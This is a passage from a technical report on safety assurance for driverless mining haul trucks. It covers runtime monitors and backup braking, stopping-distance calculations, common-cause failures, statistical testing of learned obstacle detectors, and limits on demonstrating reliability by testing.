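Here Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the range the monitor considers possible, for instance because the monitor has missed a pickup. ε*ₜ* is the probability that the check at step *t* passes commands it should have refused, given that range, and η is the remaining risk in the backup and in the engineers' proof that it works. The formula has no term for the planner. If the check is a fixed geometric calculation, every ε*ₜ* is zero and only Γ and η remain. The mine could therefore split its allowance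 of 1 in 1,000 per demand into 1 in 1,250 for failing to locate the vehicle and 1 in 5,000 for failing to brake.

The bound depends on several conditions. The planner must control the motors and steering only through the monitor, because if it can bypass the monitor even occasionally, the bound must again include the planner's error rate. The backup must work from every state that the monitor allows the truck to enter. The monitor must not relax its check when the planner reports high confidence, since a faulty planner can report high confidence in a wrong output.

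An unsafe command is more likely to get past the monitor if the planner can retry. Suppose the monitor applies a statistical test to each proposal and wrongly passes 5% of the unsafe ones, with independent errors. Wan and colleagues calculate that if the planner keeps submitting alternatives until one passes, an unsafe command gets through 40% of the time with ten candidates and 92% with fifty. Many route planners generate lots of candidates. The remedy is to bound the chance that the set of permitted commands contains an unsafe one, instead of testing each command separately.

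Wan and colleagues conclude that engineers may retrain or replace the controller without redoing the safety argument. This is only partly true for the mine, because the planner still determines how often the stop is needed. If a retrained planner gives way in 90 conflicts out of 100 instead of 99, collisions rise tenfold. To be safe with any planner, the mine would need a stop that fails on at most one demand in 100,000, assuming a bad planner causes no additional conflicts. Without a stop that reliable, the mine must keep checking how often the stop has to act.

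### The safety envelope of a loaded truck

Take a truck with a total mass of 500 tonnes travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Its kinetic energy is ½ × 500,000 × 13.9², which is about 48 megajoules. If the monitor and brakes take τ seconds to respond and the brakes alone can slow the truck at *a* metres per second squared, then the stopping distance on a descent of angle θ is:

$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2(a-g\sin\theta)}$$

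The first part is the distance covered before the brakes act, assuming the speed stays constant. In the second part, gravity (*g*, 9.81 m/s²) reduces the truck's deceleration on a descent. A 10% descent reduces it by 0.98 m/s², almost half for a truck that can brake at 2 m/s² on level ground. The table assumes a one-second delay, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Speed | Road | Braking on the level | Stopping distance |
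|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Level | 2 m/s² | 62 m |
| 50 km/h | 10% descent | 2 m/s² | 108 m |
| 40 km/h | Level | 2 m/s² | 42 m |
| 40 km/h | 10% descent | 2 m/s² | 71 m |
| 40 km/h | 10% descent, wet | 1.5 m/s² | 129 m |

The mine's safety claim covers speeds up to 40 km/h with at least 100 m of visibility. At 50 km/h, a truck on the descent could not stop in time even if it detected an obstacle 100 m away. The claim is faulty because it excludes ice but not rain. On a wet descent (last row), the trucks should go no faster than about 35 km/h, which is below the claim's limit.

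The brakes also have to absorb the energy the truck gains going downhill. Over the 94 m it takes to stop from 50 km/h on the descent, this roughly doubles the heat, from 48 to 94 megajoules. If worn or overheated brakes can provide less than 0.98 m/s² of deceleration, the truck won't stop on the descent. A monitor set up for healthy brakes and a normal load may therefore calculate a stopping distance that is much too short, so it needs measurements of brake condition and load.

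### Machines that stop slowly, or should not stop

Trains and ships have far more momentum and much weaker brakes for their mass. The figures below are again illustrative and use the same formula, allowing 10 seconds for the train's brakes to take hold and none for the ship.

| Machine | Mass | Speed | Deceleration | Kinetic energy | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | 500 t | 50 km/h | 2 m/s² | 0.048 GJ | 62 m |
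| Ore train | 30,000 t | 80 km/h | 0.2 m/s² | 7.4 GJ | 1.5 km |
| Bulk carrier | 200,000 t | 15 knots | 0.01 m/s² | 6 GJ | 3 km |

A 1% descent would lengthen the train's stopping distance to about 2.6 km. A camera on the locomotive can rarely see that far, particularly round a bend, so the train needs information from elsewhere to stay within its envelope. Signalling helps prevent collisions with other trains by letting a train enter only track known to be empty, but it gives less protection against hitting a car stalled on a level crossing. At 80 km/h, the train covers its 1.5 km stopping distance in about 66 seconds, so an obstacle detector at the crossing must report the car at least that long before the train would arrive. If the report comes later, braking can only make the collision less severe.

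Stopping may not be safe for a ship. Its rudder needs water flowing past it, so as the ship slows it loses steering and drifts with the wind and current. A one-knot current carries it a kilometre in about half an hour, which is plenty of time in open sea but not beside a reef. A safe state might instead be moving slowly towards open water, anchoring where the seabed allows, or holding position with thrusters. Each option works only in certain places and weather, so the ship needs a separate envelope for each, and its monitor must take over while at least one is still available.

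Farrell and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the radio signal may drop out. The drone cannot simply stop in mid-air, so its designers chose to have it retrace its path and land. They also describe a robotic arm for removing space debris, whose requirements seemed satisfied in simulation but exceeded what the hardware could do. A fallback therefore needs to be tested on the machine itself.

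Even a haul truck should not always stop where it is. It may be under an unstable rock face, inside an area cleared for blasting, or just over a blind crest with another truck behind it. On an icy ramp, hard braking could start a slide. If a person is in the truck's path, braking immediately is normally still best. After a fault such as a lost radio link, driving slowly to the next lay-by may be safer, but only if the equipment that steers the truck there is as reliable as the brakes.

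### The monitor must also see the obstacle

The weak point of this approach is Γ, the chance that the monitor is wrong about the situation. Applying the brakes is simple, but detecting a pickup truck in dust is difficult enough that manufacturers use learned components to do it. Putting a learned detector inside the monitor brings back the unpredictability that the monitor was meant to contain.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, use a monitor with no learned detector. It looks for obstacles in the distance measurements from a lidar, a laser scanner, with a geometric method whose limits engineers can calculate. The method is certain to detect an object of height *y* at distance *x* if:

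$$y\ge kx+b$$

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and its settings. With illustrative values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.5 m, a person 1.7 m tall is certain to be detected out to 60 m, but a crouching surveyor 0.9 m tall only out to 20 m. By the stopping-distance formula, the truck can drive at up to 49 km/h on level ground if it must always stop for a standing person, but only 26 km/h if it must always stop for a crouching one.

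This guarantee is unusually clear, but it assumes that the lidar is working properly and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, and neither assumption is safe in a pit. A truck at 50 km/h takes about eight seconds to stop, and in that time a pickup coming the other way at 40 km/h covers 88 m. The monitor would have to detect the pickup at about 150 m, instead of the 62 m needed for a stationary obstacle. Bansal and colleagues tested their main design in a simulator with parked obstacles, clear daylight and no other traffic, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform in dust.

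Their analysis is most useful for deciding what the monitor may share with the system it supervises. They prove that the guarantee fails if the monitor uses the output of any function that the main obstacle detector also depends on. For example, software on the mine's trucks might filter dust out of the lidar readings before anything else processes them. If the filter mistakes a person for dust and deletes those readings, both the planner and the protective stop will miss that person.

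Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use learned lane detection because the main obstacle detector doesn't depend on it. The monitor can then ignore objects beside the lane, which reduces needless braking. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection would be in danger anyway. That argument seems weaker for a mine. On a wide haul road, a small error in the lane position may not harm the driving but still cause the monitor to ignore a pickup at the edge of the truck's path.

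### When one cause defeats both layers

The mine's target assumes that the stop fails on one demand in 1,000, counting only occasions when the planner has already failed. Suppose engineers measured this figure in clear weather, and that 1% of the planner's failures have a cause, such as thick dust, that also blinds the stop. The probability that the stop fails when needed is then:

$$0.01+0.99\times0.001\approx0.011$$

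That is eleven times the allowance. With two demands a year, expected collisions rise from 0.002 a year (one in 500 years) to 0.022 a year (one in 45 years). Each light-vehicle driver's annual risk of death rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000.

Making the stop more reliable in clear weather barely helps. A stop ten times better would reduce collisions only from 0.022 to 0.020 a year, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. The money is better spent on measures that still work when the planner and the stop cannot see:

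| Design | Expected collisions per year |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | 0.002 |
| 1% of planner failures also defeat the stop | 0.022 |
| Same, with a stop ten times better in clear weather | 0.020 |
| Same, with position reports that work in 90% of shared failures | 0.004 |
| Same, with position reports that work in 99% of shared failures | 0.0022 |
| Same, with no position reports but a tenth as many conflicts | 0.0022 |

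A second copy of the same detector can have the same software faults as the first. According to *GURU* (2026), the established defence against such shared faults in nuclear plants is to use different designs. In a dusty mine, adding radar to a camera is a reasonable choice because dust affects radar much less. But mud on the bumper can cover both sensors, and if both feed one trained network, its errors affect both. Engineers have to check whether the sensors share a power supply, mounting, software or training data before treating them as independent.

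Position reporting avoids much of the problem. If pickups and people on foot carry transmitters that broadcast where they are, the truck can brake for someone behind a bank or inside a dust cloud. This depends on charged batteries and accurate positions, and it can't detect a visitor without a transmitter, though the mine can check for one at the gate. A high pit wall may also block both the radio signal and the truck's view at the same bend, so this layer isn't wholly independent of the truck's own sensors.

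Physical separation does not rely on these sensors. An underpass or earth bank that removes nine out of ten conflicts cuts the risk tenfold, whatever shared cause makes the sensors fail together. But it is expensive, and the road layout in a working pit keeps changing.

Speed limits help when visibility falls gradually. If dust cuts the reliable detection range to 40 m, a truck can still stop in time at 39 km/h on the level or 29 km/h on the 10% descent. The monitor has to enforce the lower limit itself, based on a measurement of its current detection range. If only the planner enforces the limit, a planner that fails to detect the dust will also drive too fast for the stop to work.

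### Results from heavy machines

In *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025) tested a version of runtime assurance on a wheeled machine with a reported weight of 6,000 kg. A neural network controlled the speed of the wheels on each side, and a monitor checked the speed error against a limit that tightened from 0.04 to 0.02 m/s during the run. If the error exceeded the limit, a more robust but less accurate controller took over for the rest of the run. Another layer could shut the machine down if that controller was also inadequate.

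In the main test, the researchers increased the motor commands by 15% at 82 seconds. The network's error crossed the limit, the backup took over, and the machine settled within about two seconds and finished its S-shaped path, though the backup tracked the path less accurately than the network. The test shows that the handover can work on real hydraulics. But the machine was moving at less than 0.2 m/s, with around 100 joules of kinetic energy against the truck's 48 million, and the monitor had to check only wheel speeds, not look for people. The experiment included only one such disturbance, which is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers didn't report unnecessary switches.

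*ADAPT* (Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of how much stopping disrupts work. The researchers tested a driverless construction-site forklift outdoors at up to 6 km/h. It stops for possible collisions and waits for a person to clear it, though it isn't a Simplex design with a verified backup. In 303 minutes it moved 84 pallets and needed 25 human interventions, or 4.8 an hour by the researchers' count. The collision avoidance system caused about two-thirds of them. Dust set it off on sunny days, and many warnings came near the edge of the forklift's map, where the researchers had set strict limits. Some stops were correct responses to people in the forklift's path, but these were rare.

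Each time the forklift stopped, a worker checked that the way was clear and pressed a button. All the interventions apart from one satellite-positioning fault took three minutes in total. The same rate would be a serious problem at the mine, where about 3.2 stops an hour over 240,000 truck-hours comes to 768,000 stops a year. If each stop took two minutes because someone had to inspect the road through a remote camera, the fleet would lose about 11% of its working time.

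Unnecessary stops can also injure people, a risk that a safety claim based only on missed obstacles would leave out. Suppose the mine reduced these stops to one per truck every ten hours, or 24,000 a year across the fleet, which would take up only 0.3% of the fleet's time. If one in 10 million stops caused a pickup to hit the truck from behind, this would add 0.0024 collisions a year, more than the entire target of 0.002.

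Reducing unnecessary stops usually means missing more real obstacles. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan and colleagues prove a limit on this trade-off:

$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge1$$

Suppose a dust cloud ahead of a truck may hide a pickup. Let α be the chance that the monitor lets the truck continue when a pickup is there, β the chance that it stops the truck when the cloud is empty, and δ a measure of how well the sensors can tell the two cases apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.1 and the mine requires an α of 0.001, the truck must stop for at least 89.9% of empty clouds. Better software cannot reduce this figure with the same sensor readings. The mine can only improve the sensors, keep pickups off the road, or have trucks approach dust slowly enough to be safe in either case.

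*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake for cars that was designed with the opposite balance. In simulations, it braked in 1.12% of trials that needed no braking, but failed to brake in 24.2% of avoidable collisions. It waits for several consecutive sensor scans to agree, which filters out false alarms but delays the response to real ones. That may be acceptable for an additional layer behind a car's other systems, but the failure rate is about 240 times too high for the mine's protective stop.

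Huemer and colleagues suggest reducing needless stops on their forklift by keeping large margins around people and moving objects and smaller ones around static obstacles. On a haul truck, this could prevent many stops for boulders and banks. But the protective stop would then almost certainly depend on a learned component to tell boulders and banks from people, and the mine would need to know how often that component gets this wrong.

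## Testing a learned detection function

The protective stop at the invented mine relies on a learned detector to locate vehicles, and it must not fail to locate a vehicle on more than 1 demand in 1,250. Engineers have to measure the detector's miss rate because nobody can work it out by reading the software. The usual score for an image classifier, the percentage of test images it gets wrong, is not much help because it treats every image and condition alike.

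### Which misses are dangerous

A detector on a moving truck gets many chances to find the same pickup, so missing it in one image may not matter. At 40 km/h on level ground, a truck needs 42 m to stop. If a parked pickup comes into view at 100 m, the truck takes about 5.2 seconds to cover the other 58 m, and a camera taking ten images a second gives the detector 52 images. On the 10% descent the stopping distance is 71 m, which leaves only 26 images.

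A dangerous miss is therefore an encounter in which the detector never reports the vehicle, or reports it too late for the truck to stop. In a test, one encounter is one complete approach to a vehicle.

### How often each condition occurs

An operational profile states how often each of the operating conditions in a safety claim occurs. (For trains, *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) cites a German specification for describing operating conditions, DIN DKE SPEC 99004.) If condition *i* accounts for a share *wᵢ* of demands, and the detector misses a fraction *pᵢ* of vehicles in that condition, its overall miss rate is:

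$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

This is Pai's sum with similar inputs grouped together. The shares have to describe demands, which may be quite unlike the mine's ordinary traffic because traffic separation and the planner probably fail more often in dust. In the illustrative profile below, visibility in "light dust" still meets the 100 m that the mine's claim requires.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Share of demands | Misses per 10,000 |
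|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60% | 40% | 1 |
| Clear night | 30% | 30% | 4 |
| Low sun | 7% | 10% | 10 |
| Light dust | 3% | 20% | 40 |

The detector's miss rate is 3.7 vehicles in 10,000 when weighted by encounters, well within its allowance of 8, but 10.6 when weighted by demands, which exceeds the allowance. Dust accounts for three-quarters of the demand-weighted misses, and halving the miss rate in dust would reduce the overall demand-weighted rate to 6.6.

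With only two demands a year, the mine can't observe the shares of demands directly. It could record the conditions in the roughly 200 conflicts that reach the planner each year and use those instead. This is an approximation, because the planner's failures may also be more common in dust.

Testers can allocate tests across conditions differently from the profile, as long as they apply the profile's weights to the results afterwards. When misses are rare, the estimate is most precise if the number of tests in each condition is proportional to *wᵢ*√*pᵢ*, using rough miss rates from a pilot study. Here about half the tests should take place in dust. With this allocation, 10,000 tests give the same precision as about 16,000 allocated by share of demands. Within each condition, testers still need to choose vehicles, positions and backgrounds at random in realistic proportions, or the measured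 *pᵢ* will be wrong.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) first worked out the hazard rate for driverless freight trains that Peleska and colleagues later reported. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is there. They justify the SIL 3 target of 10⁻⁷ an hour by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

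Each of the three detection units has two channels, with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel interprets its images with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing, and the unit reports an obstacle if either channel does. The units use differently trained networks and different software, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. An undetected obstacle therefore has to get past six channels, and if their errors are independent the hazard rate is:

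$$\text{HR}=\lambda\,(p_c\,p_n)^3$$

λ is the rate at which obstacles or badly degraded images occur, and *p_c* and *p_n* are the miss probabilities of the conventional and neural channels. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two occurrences a day and a 4% miss probability for every channel, since published results suggested that neither type could yet get below 2%. One unit then misses 0.16% of obstacles, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ an hour. (The original paper gave 6 × 10⁻⁵, which Peleska and colleagues later corrected.) Three units together miss 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, nearly 300 times below the target.

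Railway experts considered these input estimates plausible, but nobody measured them on a working train. But the result depends far more on independence than on the 4% miss rate. Suppose each channel misses 1% of ordinary obstacles and 31% of hard ones, such as dark objects at dusk, and that a tenth of obstacles are hard. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4%. Even if the channels err independently within each group, all six will miss the same obstacle about 9 times in 100,000, and the hazard rate rises to 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, 74 times the target. Separate cameras and power supplies don't prevent this, because the same obstacles are hard for every channel.

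Gleirscher and colleagues propose a check for dependence. An algorithm identifies which pixels determined each channel's result, and a chi-squared test of association shows whether the two channels' pixels are statistically linked. If they are, engineers retrain or redesign the network. This seems a poor substitute for counting joint misses, because two channels that work properly should both rely on the pixels showing the obstacle, so a link may be a good sign. But counting joint misses would take an enormous amount of data, since the target allows all six channels to miss only about one obstacle in a million.

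Weather can affect every camera at once. The researchers expect at least one channel to recognise dense fog or a snowstorm, because successive images show no distinct shapes or only noise. The train then makes an emergency stop. Thin haze that hides a dark object but leaves the rails visible might not trigger the stop.

The researchers designed another test to find types of obstacle that the network cannot recognise at all. They sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Within each class, one image can be changed gradually into another without changing the network's result. Testers then draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared, which takes 225 images on average if there are 50 equally common classes. They repeat this process until they would almost certainly have seen an extra type that the network misses, if one occurred with some chosen frequency.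 If none has appeared, they conclude with a stated confidence that the list of classes is complete.

Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this to counting errors, which needs very large samples when errors are rare. The saving in sample size looks doubtful, because testers need about three million independent images to have a 95% chance of drawing a type that makes up one obstacle in a million, however they organise the draws. The collection must also contain that type. Peleska and colleagues reported in 2023 that no public database of railway obstacles existed, and they used handwritten digits to try out their method of finding the classes.

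Each of the six channels can also raise a false alarm. If each one wrongly reported an obstacle in one image in a million, at ten images a second, the train would stop unnecessarily about every five hours. Peleska and colleagues suggest that, once the channels improve, requiring two of the three units to agree could reduce these stops.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

A detector may do well on average in one of the four conditions in the mine's profile but fail badly in some small part of it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same weighted sum but divides the space of possible inputs much more finely, into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on the observation that, in real image collections, pictures of different kinds of object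 always differ by at least some minimum amount.

The method estimates how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution. It then generates many slightly different inputs within each cell and measures the fraction that the network misclassifies. Multiplying the two figures for each cell and adding the products gives the probability of misclassifying a random input.

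The first test used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' error rates was 0.30%, and weighting the cells by frequency raised it to 0.49%. The network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two categories, where many of the data points also lay.

On ordinary test points, however, the network's error rate was 1.8%, almost four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low average across cells as a sign that small changes to an input rarely cause the network to make errors. The average may also be low because, when a cell contains no labelled data, they treat the network's own majority answer as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method records almost no errors there.

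An image has too many pixels to list all the cells, so the researchers compress each image into a few numbers, estimate frequencies from those, and test only a random sample of cells. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment, using eight numbers per image. The vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to provoke mistakes, led to a lower estimated probability of misclassification than ordinary training. Weighting by frequency made little difference, because the inputs were spread fairly evenly.

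The ground vehicle was a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its detector's average precision, a common accuracy score, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that the training may have made the robot less reliable overall. A mine that retrains its detector to resist dust or glare could have the same problem, so it should also test the new version in clear weather.

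Dong and colleagues say it is hard to learn the frequencies of complex images from sparse data, to find the right label for an empty cell, and to know how inputs vary within a cell. They also assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they admit is difficult to justify. Their model covers what an object is but not where it is or how soon the detector finds it, even though a late detection on a haul truck is a dangerous miss.

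### From image errors to missed encounters

Both methods start from the error rate on a single image or request to the detector. Gleirscher and colleagues then multiply this rate by the number of obstacles per hour, as if the detector processed each obstacle only once, although Peleska and colleagues assume ten processing cycles a second. Counting each obstacle once is reasonable if the detector misses a given obstacle throughout the approach, but too pessimistic if it misses the obstacle in some cycles and detects it in others.

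Suppose a detector misses 1 image in 1,000 and has ten images, or one second, to find a pickup. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing the pickup in all ten images is (10⁻³)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If a detector that misses the pickup in the first image also misses it in the other nine, the probability is 10⁻³. The same error rate per image can therefore give a probability that is negligible or one that exceeds the mine's whole allowance, depending on how the errors are correlated.

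Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why failures tend to cluster. The inputs that cause a program to fail are often similar to one another, and a machine's surroundings change gradually, so once its inputs enter such a region they tend to linger there. A failure may also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. They describe this with two numbers, the probability *x* that any one execution of the program fails and the probability Λ that an execution fails when the one before it did. If each image counts as one execution, the probability of ten successive misses is *x*Λ⁹:

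| Chance of missing the next image after a miss (Λ) | Probability of ten successive misses |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent errors) | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.99 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁻³ |

On a truck, successive images of a parked pickup are nearly identical, so Λ is likely to be close to 1. Engineers could try to measure Λ, but a single constant is a crude description because the detector may miss some pickups for a moment and others for the entire approach. Counting encounters avoids this problem.

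Suppose a supplier tests a detector on 2,000 encounters with 50 images each, and it misses the vehicle in 100 of the 100,000 images. If those misses fall in 100 different encounters, the detector still found every vehicle. If they are all the images from two encounters, it missed two vehicles in 2,000, which is a higher rate than the mine allows. The error rate per image is 0.1% in both cases. The confidence bound should also be calculated from 2,000 trials, not 100,000.

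*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) counts in this way over 500 complete runs of each version of a simulated train that uses AI to recognise signals in a shunting yard. One safeguard stops the train if the detector finds no signal where the map shows one, but a missed signal could still lead to an overrun in cases the safeguard did not cover. A mine cannot use this safeguard for pickups, because no map shows where they will be.

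Encounters can be correlated too. Fifty approaches to one parked pickup on the same afternoon are closer to one independent test than to fifty. Testers should spread their encounters across days, vehicles, drivers and stretches of road, and treat each group of similar encounters as a unit when calculating uncertainty.

### Conditions missing from the tests

No profile includes everything that will happen on a haul road. For example, a contractor may arrive with a kind of low trailer that the detector has never seen. The mine can estimate how often such encounters will happen with the Good–Turing method, a standard statistical technique. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If the mine classifies 5,000 encounters by vehicle, lighting and background and finds ten kinds that occurred only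 once, it can expect about 0.2% of future encounters to be of a new kind.

If we cautiously assume that the detector misses every unfamiliar vehicle, these misses alone come to 0.2%, two and a half times the whole allowance. Even halving its misses in dust would leave room for only 1.4 more misses in 10,000, so the detector would have to find about 93% of unfamiliar vehicles. Testers can check whether it does by withholding some kinds of vehicle from training and using them only in tests.

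The estimate depends on how finely the mine sorts its encounters, and it assumes that future encounters will resemble past ones. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile from live data and using software that detects sudden changes in it. Neither measure gives protection on the new trailers' first day on the road, though both help after that.

### Simulation that differs from the site

Simulators let engineers stage thousands of dangerous encounters without endangering anyone. Dong and colleagues consider them necessary, provided that engineers can justify their realism, cover enough scenarios and run at least some real-world tests. In their underwater study, the training images came from a large simulated pool and the tests took place in a simulated tank of a different size. Because one simulator produced both sets of images, the tests show whether the detector works in a new layout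 but not whether it works in real water.

The best remedy is to repeat a sample of the simulated encounters at the mine and compare the results. Comparing miss rates alone is inefficient because misses are rare. Suppose the detector misses 2 vehicles in 1,000 in light dust in the simulator, but 4 in 1,000 at the mine. In 200 site tests, engineers should expect 0.8 misses, compared with 0.4 if the simulator were right, so they will probably see none or one in either case.

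Comparing the distance at which the detector first reports the vehicle is more informative, because every successful test produces a measurement. If the detector typically detects a pickup at 95 m in simulated dust and at 80 m in real dust, a few dozen approaches may be enough to reveal the difference. Engineers can then correct the simulated dust or add a margin. However, good agreement on ordinary encounters is weak evidence of agreement on the rare ones that nobody can stage on site, which are the main reason for using a simulator.

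### Errors in the labels

To count misses, testers have to know when a vehicle was there. People usually label the recorded images by eye, and they can miss dusty pickups for the same reasons the detector does. Suppose a detector misses 10 vehicles in 10,000 recorded encounters, and the labellers overlook five of the same vehicles. Testers would then measure a miss rate of 5 in 10,000, which is within the mine's allowance, although the true rate of 10 in 10,000 exceeds it.

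Checking the results can make this bias worse. Engineers tend to investigate apparent misses and remove those caused by a wrong label. They have little reason to recheck images in which the detector and the label both mark the road as clear, so the corrections all favour the detector.

The best defence is a separate record of where the vehicles are. In a staged test, the crew parks the pickup and records its position, so nobody has to find it in an image. In ordinary traffic, the mine can use the position transmitters on its vehicles and investigate every case where a transmitter reports a pickup ahead and the detector does not. Neither method is complete, because staged encounters may lack whatever makes real demands difficult, and some visitors may not carry transmitters.

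## Calculating a bound from test demands and operating hours

Once testers can count missed encounters properly, they can calculate how many demands the protective stop at the invented mine must pass before the mine can claim that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose the stop fails on each demand with probability *p*, and that no outcome affects the next. It then passes *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, *n* must be so large that a stop exactly at the claimed limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

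$$(1-p)^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the mine needs 2,995 demands without a failure for 95% confidence and 4,603 for 99%. The test demands must resemble real ones, and retraining the detector partway through normally resets the count to zero.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that this kind of confidence means software worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This is a property of the test and does not mean that this particular stop has a 95% probability of meeting the bound. If twenty suppliers each submitted a stop that was slightly too unreliable to meet the bound, one of them would pass on average.

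A good stop can also fail the test. One that fails on 1 demand in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the mine allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure, which raises the number of demands to about 4,740 and gives the same stop a better than 90% chance of passing. But they must choose this plan before they start. If they begin with 2,995 demands and extend the test only when one fails, a stop whose failure rate is right at the mine's limit gets a second chance to pass, and the true confidence drops from 95% to about 92%.

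### How long the evidence takes to collect

In normal operation the mine's stops face about two demands a year, so 2,995 demands would take some 1,500 years. The other layers of protection have much more to do, and the same formula gives far shorter times for them:

| Layer | Bound | Failure-free events for 95% confidence | Time in normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic separation | 1 in 1,000 encounters | 2,995 | 5 days |
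| Planner | 1 in 100 conflicts | 299 | 18 months |
| Protective stop | 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 | 1,500 years |

Traffic separation and the planner will sometimes fail, so the mine will have to count those failures and observe more events than the table shows. It can observe these events without staging them, but it has to stage the demands on the stop. At 20 staged approaches a day, a crew would finish in about 150 working days. For 95% confidence that all three bounds hold together, the mine can require 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the total for the stop to 4,093 demands.

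The mine's limits for the stop are 1 failure in 1,250 demands for locating the vehicle and 1 in 5,000 for braking. Showing each separately would take 3,744 and 14,978 demands, so testing the stop as a whole takes fewer. However, every needless stop also uses the brakes. Even if the mine cuts needless stops to 24,000 a year, seven and a half months of them would provide all the braking evidence, provided that the trucks brake as hard for a false alarm as for a person. Needless stops would not show that the detector finds pickups, which is the part most in doubt.

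Suppliers often prefer to quote operating hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the European rail target for accidents that typically affect very few people, takes about 30 million hours. The mine's 40 trucks would need 125 years. A fleet of 2,500 trucks, about the number that EACON says it has automated, would need two years if every truck worked the same hours in comparable conditions and ran the same software throughout.

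Two collision-free years in such a fleet would not show that the mine's own target had been met. The rail target allows twelve times as many collisions, so the large fleet would need 24 collision-free years to demonstrate the mine's target. If demands arose as often as they do at the mine, the two years would include only about 250 demands on the stops. Passing all of them would support a bound of about 1 in 84 for the stop itself.

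### The limits of testing alone

Some targets are too strict for any feasible test. Even the fleet of 2,500 trucks would need 200 years to demonstrate aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for its worst failures. The target is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They argue that nobody has a way to show, before complex software enters service, that it meets such a target.

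They begin with an assessor who has no idea how often the software fails. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this assessor's probability of seeing another *t* hours without one is:

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is therefore 50%, and the chance of twenty more is less than 5%. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but an assessor who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure and will test for only 1,000 hours must be almost that confident before testing begins.

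Developers can also try to show higher reliability by fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system improved in this way. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times, so each improvement required proportionally more testing than the last. Frequent faults show up early, and those that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix might also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can give confidence that it has not.

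A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all *n* systems built with a method have succeeded, and the assessor knows nothing else about the method, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the eleventh system does not succeed is 1 in 12. Combining the record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect the gain to be dramatic.

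Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA raised similar worries in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that the basic message was still valid, though cheap computing had changed the details. Engineers can now simulate enormous numbers of tests, so the amount of testing is less of an obstacle. The remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the rule that decides whether each result was correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out the kind of dust that blinds the detector, running it for another billion hours will not remove that 1%.

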